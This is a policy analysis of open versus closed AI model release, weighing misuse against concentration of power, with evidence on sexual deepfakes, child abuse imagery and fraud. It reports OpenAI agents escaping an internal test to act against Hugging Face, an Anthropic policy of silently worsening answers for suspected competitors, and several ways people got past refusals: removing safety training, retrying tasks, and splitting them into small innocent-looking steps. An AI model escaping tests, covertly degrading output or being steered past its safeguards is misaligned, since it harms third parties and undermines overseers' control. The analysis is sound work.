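# Individual and societal risk in open and closed AI model release

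## What are open and closed release, and whose risk is at stake?

Developers let other people use their AI models in two main ways, open release and closed release. In an open release, the developer publishes the model itself, and anyone can download it. In a closed release, the developer keeps the model, and other people use it through an app or a paid service. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, such as GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

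Anyone can misuse an openly released model, and no one can recall it, whereas keeping models closed leaves a few companies to decide who may use them and what they will do. One argument is that openness raises harm to individuals but lowers the danger to society as a whole. Testing this argument requires defining its terms before turning to the evidence, because people use "open", "individual" and "societal" in more than one sense.

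### Weights and the range of access

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

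An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open even if the developer publishes nothing else and the licence forbids some uses. They concede that a two-way split between open and closed is reductive, but they keep it because many of the risks people attribute to open models begin when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

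People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it. Most developers release much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, as examples of fully open-source models, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

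Bengio and colleagues lay out the possibilities as a range of seven steps. The table follows their scheme, with OLMo added from Lambert's list.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into their own products | Claude 4 |
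| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own examples, through the provider's service | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also inspect the training, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without restrictions | Use, change and share everything | OLMo |

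The biggest step for safety is from the fourth row to the fifth, because from there on the developer no longer has the only copy of the model, but one of many.

Developers also choose *who* gets access, which the table leaves out. In June 2026 Anthropic made its Fable 5 model available to all users but restricted Mythos 5 to partners in its Glasswing programme, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Limiting a model's more dangerous abilities to people or organisations the developer has approved is called vetted access. Both models were closed, but to very different degrees. A developer can also change how open a model is over time. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models' weights, describes monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders as stages on the way to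 full release.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, even at reduced numerical precision, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. Small models run on a personal computer. People who lack the hardware for a large model can rent machines by the hour or pay a company that hosts open models, though with a hosting company there is again a middleman between them and the weights.

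### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

A closed provider can keep managing its model after release because every request passes through machines it controls. Most of its power to prevent harm comes from this control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

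A provider can scan incoming requests for signs of fraud or hacking, but when someone runs a downloaded model at home, the developer receives no requests to scan. Kapoor and colleagues note a partial exception: platforms that host open models know which models they are serving and might agree to watch for misuse on the developer's behalf. This would only catch people who use such a platform, and careful criminals have good reason to avoid them.

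Filters are programs outside the model that check each incoming request or outgoing answer. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable the filters. Bans and identity checks are also ineffective against a person who runs the model privately, because that person has no account with the developer.

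Patching is less effective for open models than for closed ones. When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw, it changes the model on its servers and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to switch to it, and people exploiting the flaw will keep using the old one.

Open and closed release differ most plainly in whether the developer can withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but every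 existing copy would have kept working.

An even more abrupt withdrawal came on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived at 5:21 p.m. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. By the start of July, the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). A closed model can therefore be withdrawn and restored within weeks. A government can also force its withdrawal, which is a different sort of risk. No such order could have disabled the copies of an open model that people already had.

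Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a published model keeps that training in its weights. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. Often even fine-tuning is unnecessary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes trials of two leading open models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying the same task a few more times.

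Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may hold up better than training a model to refuse, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

The loss of control is permanent because weights are files that anyone who downloads them can copy. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers. It does little against someone who has already saved the file or can find it elsewhere. Altered copies spread in the same way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that once one person has removed the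 safeguards and shared the result, many others can use it without knowing how to remove them. They also point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer can therefore correct a mistaken decision to wait, after some delay, but cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish.

This is an argument for caution before publishing, but it doesn't show that closed models are under control. Users can trick closed models into harmful answers too, and a provider that could monitor or ban users may do so badly or not at all. Closed weights may also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

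Permanence is also a benefit of open weights, according to AISI, because a provider cannot change or retire a model that people have come to depend on. A hospital that runs its own copy, for example, would not have lost the model on 12 June.

### Who suffers the harm, and who causes it

The phrase "individual and societal risk" can mean two things, and the argument about openness is different for each.

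On the first reading, "individual" and "societal" describe who is harmed. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal study of AI harms, uses the words this way. It treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. If police use a facial recognition system that makes more errors with people of colour, a man it misidentifies suffers individual harm. All the people it misidentifies suffer collective harm, which for Smuha is the sum of the individual harms. Everyone, including people who never encounter the system, suffers societal harm from living in a society that treats its members unequally. Smuha holds that this societal harm goes beyond any sum of individual harms.

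On the second reading, "individual" and "societal" describe who causes the harm. Individual risk is what a lone user might do with a model, and societal risk is what a company or a state might do with one. *TASRA* (2023), for example, sorts large-scale AI risks by culprit. It takes harm to society as given and distinguishes cases by whether the AI's creators were one identifiable group, whether they intended the harm, and whether they were acting for a government. Criminals and states therefore fall into separate categories, though both can damage a whole society.

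The two readings are easy to confuse because they often classify a case the same way. A swindler who uses a model to defraud a pensioner is one person harming another. A government that uses AI to seize permanent power is an institution harming a whole society. The readings classify two other cases differently.

In the first, a lone attacker uses a model's help to make a pathogen and starts a pandemic that threatens everyone. This has not happened, but developers take the possibility seriously. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence of danger than showing that the models provide it.

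In the second, an institution is responsible for harm to a single person, as when a large company's chatbot harms one of its users. The obvious model is the GPT-4o update, which, without any attacker involved, could encourage a vulnerable person to hurt themselves.

The claim that openness raises individual risk and lowers societal risk is close to true by definition if "individual" and "societal" describe who causes the harm. Publishing weights gives lone users more power and reduces institutions' advantage over everyone else. But the claim could easily be false if the words describe who suffers the harm, because openness might empower a lone attacker with a pathogen, and the result would be a disaster for society. An argument for the claim in the first sense therefore doesn't establish it in the second.

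Another reason to prefer sorting by victim is that, with open weights, it is often unclear who the culprit is, while the victim is usually much easier to identify. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from artificial speech, distinguishes between those who create an AI system, those who deploy it, and those affected by it. A published model can involve still more parties. For example, one company trains it, a stranger removes the safeguards, and somebody else downloads the altered copy and uses it to commit fraud.

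From here on, "individual-level harm" means harm that falls on particular people, usually in many separate incidents, whoever causes it. Examples are fraud and sexual deepfakes. This includes Smuha's collective harm, so a million frauds still count as individual-level harm, even if they cause a great deal of misery in total. "Societal-level danger" means the chance of an event or lasting change that damages a whole society at once, such as a pandemic, an infrastructure collapse or a seizure of power. The actor, whether a lone user, a company or a state, is identified separately. The boundary between the two categories is not perfectly sharp. If fraud became so common that people stopped trusting any phone call or payment, the separate incidents would have turned into a lasting change for everyone.

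Both kinds of harm existed before open-weight models, so a decision to publish depends on marginal risk. This is the risk a release adds to what closed models, other open models and older tools already make possible.

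## Why might open release harm individuals but protect society?

The argument that openness harms individuals but protects society has six steps:

1. Publishing a model's weights removes the gatekeeper, so small-scale misuse rises.
2. An attack on a whole society needs materials, skill and scale that a model does not supply, and existing defences would catch most attempts.
3. Closed release leaves control of the most capable models with a few companies or governments.
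4. Whoever controls a highly capable AI that obeys its owner could escape every existing check on their power.
5. If everyone has such AI, regulators, rivals and citizens can use it to check one another.
6. Openness therefore raises the smaller danger, misuse against individuals, and lowers the larger one, to society as a whole.

No single work sets out all six steps, so this version of the argument combines several texts. The fullest statement comes from Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They accept that open models may do some unpreventable harm to individuals and communities, and in the same section they call open models key to avoiding existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. But they never present that harm as something to accept in exchange for avoiding existential risk. According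 to a footnote, not all of the paper's 25 authors agree with everything in it. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a version for a 2024 machine learning conference, argues for open release only in the near and medium term, whereas the fourth and fifth steps concern the far more capable AI of the long term.

Other sources describe a similar tradeoff between misuse and concentrated power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closest. It says that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but have greater potential for misuse. It also warns that some models might enable acute misuse if open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if closed. It does not claim that the misuse falls mainly on individuals, or that one danger is larger. A newsletter article, AI Safety Cape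 Town's *The Impact of Decentralising AI on the US-China Arms Race*, draws the same contrast and adds that centralised AI may be easier to hold to account.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the short-term societal dangers of proprietary AI are considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his view but concludes that people fill the gaps in the evidence with their priorities. Those who care most about the distribution of power tend to favour openness, while those who care most about safety may favour either open or closed release.

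### Misuse against one person and misuse at scale

Critics of open models start from the first premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it to a US Senate committee in July 2023. He told senators that an uncontrolled release puts a model entirely out of its developer's hands, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*, 2026). In October 2026 his colleague Guillaume Princen went further and told Bloomberg TV that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, 2026). That may be true if "risk" means misuse, but it doesn't address the argument for openness, which is that misuse isn't the only risk.

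Publishing weights can also make closed models easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones, without the monitoring a closed provider would apply.

Eiras and colleagues accept only a weak form of the first premise. They list scams, harassment, sexual content and disinformation among the main near-term harms, and they consider it a drawback of open models that nobody can roll them back. But they think openness adds only marginally to the harm, because users have also broken the safeguards of closed models, for example by writing requests in a cipher or in another language. They want governments to regulate improper use and society to support the victims. Developers would not be liable for illegal use of their models unless they had encouraged it, so the burden of openness would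 fall mostly on victims and the public.

They also doubt that closed AI will be better for individuals in the long run. They name seven risks that closed AI would make worse, and label four of them "individual": mental illness, cognitive atrophy, diminished intimacy and eroded autonomy. They reason that companies profit when customers become dependent on them. If they are right, it is too simple to say that open models hurt individuals and closed models endanger society.

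The second premise matters more because it has to rule out catastrophes. Eiras and colleagues divide threats into informational ones, such as fraud and disinformation, and material ones, such as nuclear and biological weapons. They argue that the difficulty of buying, transporting, assembling and delivering materials, rather than a lack of knowledge, stops people from carrying out material attacks. Governments have spent decades learning to control these materials, such as the uranium for a nuclear bomb.

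Informational attacks don't require materials that are hard to get, such as uranium, but large ones leave traces. For example, a disinformation campaign to swing an election needs many social media accounts and produces unusual traffic, which platforms and network operators can look for.

To support this, Eiras and colleagues rate the skills and resources that each kind of attack requires, both against an individual, such as a random person without special protection, and "at scale", such as against the thousands or millions of people needed to influence an election. They also rate the existing safeguards against large-scale attacks.

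| Threat | Attacker's needs: individual target | Attacker's needs: at scale | Existing safeguards at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Low to medium | Very high | Excellent |
| Cyberattack, cyberwar | Medium | Very high | Excellent |
| Disinformation | Low | Very high | Excellent |
| Deepfakes | Low | Very high | Excellent |
| Intellectual property theft | Medium | Very high | Good |
| Nuclear weapon | Medium | Very high | Excellent |
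| Biological weapon | Medium | Very high | Very good |
| Chemical weapon, "dirty" nuclear bomb, autonomous weapons | Medium | Very high | Very good |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. Every threat in the table, from deepfakes to nuclear weapons, is rated "very high" at scale, so readers can't tell from the ratings which large attack is closest to becoming feasible. Some ratings are also hard to make sense of. For example, a nuclear weapon is rated as taking only medium skill and resources when its target is one obscure person.

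An attack can also be at scale without endangering society. A million separate frauds, for example, are still individual-level harm as defined earlier. More worryingly, an attack can start small and still endanger society. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen may need to infect only a few people, who then infect others, and the table rates a small biological attack as needing only medium skill and resources. Malicious software that copies itself raises the same problem. The second premise is therefore weakest for attacks that spread by themselves, which are among the most important for it to exclude.

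The ratings also apply only for a limited time. Eiras and colleagues divide AI's development into a near-term stage of early use, a mid-term stage of wide adoption, and a long-term stage that begins with a breakthrough that makes AI dramatically more capable. The table covers only the first two. In 2024 they saw no evidence that AI could discover new, valuable software flaws, and they thought large automated attacks would be less effective than expert human hackers. Their assessment of hacking now looks outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and carried out about 17,600 actions against the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026).

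On biology, Eiras and colleagues argue that useful information is already available elsewhere and that laboratory work is the main obstacle, though they acknowledge that future progress may change this. They also ask developers of AI tools designed specifically for bioengineering to limit access where possible, which seems inconsistent with the argument that information adds little.

### The danger from whoever controls the AI

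Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued for the third premise in a 2024 essay. The essay describes how AI developers used to share their methods and then became more closed. OpenAI initially made openness part of its brand but later said that this had been wrong. The French company Mistral launched as an open lab in 2023 and withheld its largest model the next year. The essay calls concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that discussions of AI safety tend to overlook. A list of language-model risks by DeepMind researchers, for example, mentions it only indirectly.

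The danger Chatham House describes is mostly economic and democratic. Schools, charities and small businesses would depend on one of a few AI providers, and indirectly on an even smaller number of cloud companies. The essay argues that only measures to decentralise and democratise access can mitigate this, and that governments should treat decentralisation as a goal in its own right, like antitrust policy. Open weights would reduce dependence on AI providers but not necessarily on cloud companies, since people who can't afford the hardware for a large open model may rent it from those same companies.

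In August 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a leading closed provider, expressed fears that too few people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026). Banning open models might concentrate control further. An online forum post, *What am I missing re open source LLMs*, argues that the more powerful AI seems to people, the more oppressive such a ban would have to be, and the harder they would fight over who runs the body that enforces it.

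The fourth premise extends this worry about markets to catastrophe. Eiras and colleagues imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They assume "technical alignment", meaning that the system behaves according to the intentions, values and safety requirements of its "creators and providers". This definition doesn't require the system to serve its users or humanity, so a company with a technically aligned AGI could use it for whatever the company wanted.

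The threat might come from a rogue insider or from the company's ordinary pursuit of profit. Eiras and colleagues mention tobacco companies, drug makers and social media firms, which critics accuse of putting profit above their customers' health. Society can limit the damage such companies do, but Eiras and colleagues find it "inconceivable" that this balance of power would survive if one corporation or government had a closed, technically aligned AGI, especially if it kept the system secret.

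They give little argument for this and do not explain how the owner would overcome courts, police forces or armies, though the claim depends heavily on that explanation. They also describe a single owner, but closed release might leave four or five companies with comparable systems, which could restrain one another to some degree, as rival states do. Eiras and colleagues worry about a closed oligopoly, but mainly because it would manipulate consumers and capture regulators in pursuit of profit. Those harms are serious, but much less extreme than escaping every check. The fourth premise therefore requires more concentration than the third establishes.

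The balance-of-power argument also depends on people being able to control the AI. If AGI arrives before anyone has solved technical alignment, Eiras and colleagues expect that nobody could contain it, so it would hardly matter whether its developer had published the weights. They argue that openness could still help before then, because more scientists could work on alignment and the public would see warning signs earlier, but these research benefits are separate from the balance of power.

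### Wide access as a check on power

In their fifth premise, Eiras and colleagues propose open AGI as the remedy. They argue that regulators could use it to keep corporations in check and consumers could use it to protect their own interests. Each party could align the system to its own ends, so none would get far ahead of the others. They also hope that openly developed AGI would help societies find better ways to resolve conflicts, though they concede that the necessary alignment research does not yet exist.

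Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a version of this argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, according to Stanciuc. He was referring to some having far better AI than others, whether the gap is between attackers and their targets, a few companies and the public, or a few countries and the rest. His example was the July attack on Hugging Face. His team turned to closed models for help, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so the team used a version of GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

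Delangue runs a company whose business is sharing open models, so he is not neutral. His example shows how openness could help a defender whom a closed provider has shut out. But it illustrates the fourth premise poorly, because the agents had escaped from a test and nobody at OpenAI was using an obedient AI to gain power over Hugging Face.

LeCun's version is more combative. 凤凰网 reports that on 22 November 2026 he reposted a video of Amodei's Senate testimony and accused him of exaggerating AI's dangers for years to outlaw open models and keep control for himself. The article supports LeCun with the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research vice-president, at first released only a reduced version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. When researchers at Cornell University later tested how credible the models'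 output was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so withholding the full model apparently did little to protect the public. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to the models of 2026, and warnings can be true even if those who issue them have a commercial motive.

LeCun does not seem to need the catastrophic form of the fourth premise. Forlini (2026) reports his view of that danger in the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the passage that CSET quotes, he worried that proprietary systems would soon mediate everyone's "digital diet". He argued for open AI again in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026. In his article on the event, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) concludes that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries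 and companies to rely on.

Someone can fear concentrated power and still reject the second premise. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. He objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it.

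Konwinski doesn't want "openness at all costs", though. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would give scientists from many organisations the computing power and model access they need to work at the frontier. It could let outsiders study and criticise the most capable AI without publishing every model's weights. If it worked, it would weaken Chatham House's claim that only decentralised access can help, or at least show that access can be decentralised in more than one way.

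### Which premises carry the conclusion

The first premise, that openness increases small-scale misuse, only describes a harm of openness. It does not support the claim that openness protects society, and the case for openness would be stronger if small-scale misuse did not rise.

The rest of the argument compares two changes. Let *M* be the amount by which publishing weights raises the yearly chance of a society-wide catastrophe through misuse. Let *P* be the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of one through concentrated power. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, openness makes society safer when

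*P* > *M*.

The second premise puts *M* close to zero, and the third, fourth and fifth together make *P* greater than zero. The second premise is so valuable to defenders of openness because, if *M* really is close to zero, even a modest *P* is enough, and they don't have to estimate either number precisely.

Suppose publishing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.2 percentage points. Openness could still be the safer choice, but only if it lowered the danger from concentrated power by more than 0.2 points. Defenders of open release would have to estimate the chance that a company or government uses AI to escape all control, and how much open weights reduce that chance. Both are very hard to estimate, and people who guess differently can reach opposite conclusions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which CSET quotes against LeCun, has argued that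 for some highly capable models the risks of open release may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

A failure of the fifth premise would weaken the argument more. Even if closed control is as dangerous as Eiras and colleagues fear, publishing weights would not help if the published models could not serve as a check. A company might publish its second-best model and keep its best private. Citizens might have the weights but not the computers to run them, or attack might be easier than defence. In any of these cases *P* falls towards zero, and individuals suffer more misuse while society gains nothing. If the second premise failed as well, openness would raise both kinds of risk.

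The premises also describe different AI, which is a problem even if each is plausible by itself. Eiras and colleagues defend the second premise for models roughly like those of 2024 and the fourth for AGI, but the conclusion needs both to hold for the same model. An AI that could help one company outmanoeuvre every regulator could plausibly also help a small group get around controls on dangerous materials. The assumption of obedience makes this worse, since anyone who downloads the weights of a published AGI, whether a regulator or a terrorist, can retrain it to serve their own aims.

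Defenders of openness can reply that the terrorist's opponents would have AGI too. This reply relies on the fifth premise again, and they would now have to show that shared AI would stop catastrophic attacks as well as restrain powerful companies. LeCun's version avoids this difficulty because the danger he describes, a few companies controlling what everyone reads, requires no models more capable than present ones, so he has to defend the second premise only for those. That danger is also milder than a permanent seizure of power, so a smaller risk of catastrophic misuse would outweigh it.

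## How much do open models add to harm against individuals?

The first premise of the argument for openness is that publishing weights increases small-scale misuse. The size of the increase depends on how much harm there is, what share of it people cause with open models, and how much of that share a closed service would have prevented. The last number matters most, because it separates the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues ask about from the total, but it is also the hardest to find. Even the amount of harm is only partly known. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

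### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. They offer the best evidence on open models because researchers can collect the images and try to work out which model made them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) does this for one board on 4chan, an anonymous message site. Users of the board post a photograph of someone, sometimes an acquaintance, and ask for a pornographic version. Over 41 days from late January 2026, the researchers found 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third videos. More than half showed people who were not celebrities.

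They then ran a commercial detector that estimates which model produced an image or video. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. All four families include models that anyone can download, so open models probably account for at least 58% of those images and 74% of the videos.

These shares are approximate. They leave out 2,363 "undress" images, real photographs in which AI has replaced only the clothing, because the detector could not reliably trace them. The detector also identifies the model family but not where the model was run, so it cannot distinguish someone using Stable Diffusion at home from a website running it for paying customers.

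The board's users are also unusually skilled. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared a different 4chan community with six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. The 4chan users swapped open models and taught newcomers to use them, while promoters on Reddit advertised commercial "nudify" apps, which undress the person in an uploaded photograph. The model that 4chan users mentioned most for this purpose came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. A survey of Reddit users' images might therefore have produced quite different shares.

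Keeping a model on a company's servers protects people only if the company is willing to refuse harmful requests. The operators of nudify apps see every request and could refuse it, but their business is selling fake nude images of people. Some charge as little as six cents an image, according to Cui and colleagues.

Open weights also let users adapt a model to depict a particular victim. They usually do this by training a LoRA, a small add-on file, on pictures of the person so that the model can reproduce their likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting real people, most of them LoRAs. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Of the roughly 2,000 variants analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and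 about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Not all of these variants were for pornography, and one download could produce anywhere from no images to thousands. But the timing of uploads gives a rough idea of how much a single release can add. Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of variants depicting real people jumped that month. By December, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai, the main site for sharing them, depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues, who counted the variants, could not count the victims, and some of the people using Flux would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion.

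Removing the tools afterwards is difficult. Nearly all the pornographic variants that Cui and colleagues traced were on an archive site, and the original hosts had already deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once. But Medeiros and colleagues regard Civitai's later ban on real people's likenesses as evidence that a hosting site can act effectively.

Eiras and colleagues would rather regulate improper use than the models themselves. Early evidence on this approach is discouraging. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week MrDeepFakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other sites until September 2025. They used each site's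 other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the House vote and the shutdown. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and they saw no sign that the sites were taking material down. These results reflect the law's announcement more than its enforcement, which had barely begun.

### What a closed service can stop

The largest documented burst of sexualised deepfakes came from a closed product. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, gained the ability to edit images in December 2025, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced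 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The non-profit's broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate sample of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Many of these pictures would be too mild to count in the 4chan study, which also covered a single message board rather than a whole service. The totals are therefore not comparable, but they do show that closed models are not safe by default.

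X restricted the feature on 14 January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations with Grok from mid-February to late March. In about 3% of the 50,000 conversations that produced an image, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made one. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 65% of images because the definitions differ, but abuse probably fell a great deal.

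The remaining abuse shows that a closed service may have trouble filtering harmful requests but can easily ban the users who make them. Many users worked in small steps, asking for a lower neckline, a sheerer fabric or a different pose, and a filter that judged each request alone could miss what they were trying to produce. But the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have prevented many cases by banning nine accounts. The most prolific producer on the 4chan board made 780 deepfakes, and if he made them with an open model on his own computer, no developer could have stopped him.

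### Images of child sexual abuse

The case against open models is strongest for child abuse imagery, although the numbers are less exact. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF also received 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

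Open video models became much more widely available in 2025, which may explain part of the increase in videos. But the IWF's totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, as the charity acknowledges on its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of videos in circulation may therefore have grown by more or less than the 260-fold rise in the IWF's count.

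The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice". It gives no percentage for open models, but it describes how offenders choose their tools, which is better evidence of marginal risk than a percentage would be. Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the companies running them might keep records and identify users. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. In December 2025 a single forum offered 202 custom models, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce identified victims' likenesses.

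These offenders avoid closed services because someone may be watching, so monitoring deters them even when a filter fails. Without open models, some would presumably have risked using a hosted service and others would have given up. Other, less careful offenders do use closed services. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that the IWF had found people using Grok's own app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

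### Fraud, voice cloning and phishing

Researchers know much less about which models fraudsters use. The most detailed recent cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them involved Claude, a closed model.

One was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The apps promised real people, but about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Users had to buy credits to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people to do what Claude could not, such as video calls, and mixed their profiles with the fake ones.

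Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was almost useless here. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and nothing in a conversation showed that the user had been promised a human. Anthropic eventually discovered the network and banned its accounts. If the studio had run an open model on its own machines, it could have avoided that ban, though perhaps not removal from the app stores.

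Claude did better against openly malicious requests. It refused nine out of ten plainly harmful requests from a user in Iran who wanted to build fake login pages and spyware to use on other Iranians. The user got further by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A more capable group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, automated most of its phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware). Claude helped it register web addresses, send the emails and check who had fallen for them. The group mainly targeted officials and defence companies, but the same methods would work against anyone with an email account.

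Voice cloning is even harder to assess. Anthropic mentions one case in which someone used Claude to help clone the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda. That is impersonation rather than fraud, and we can learn little from it about how often scammers clone a relative's voice or which software they use. There seems to be no study of voice fraud comparable to the 4chan study. Phone calls usually aren't recorded, so there is no audio for a detector to examine.

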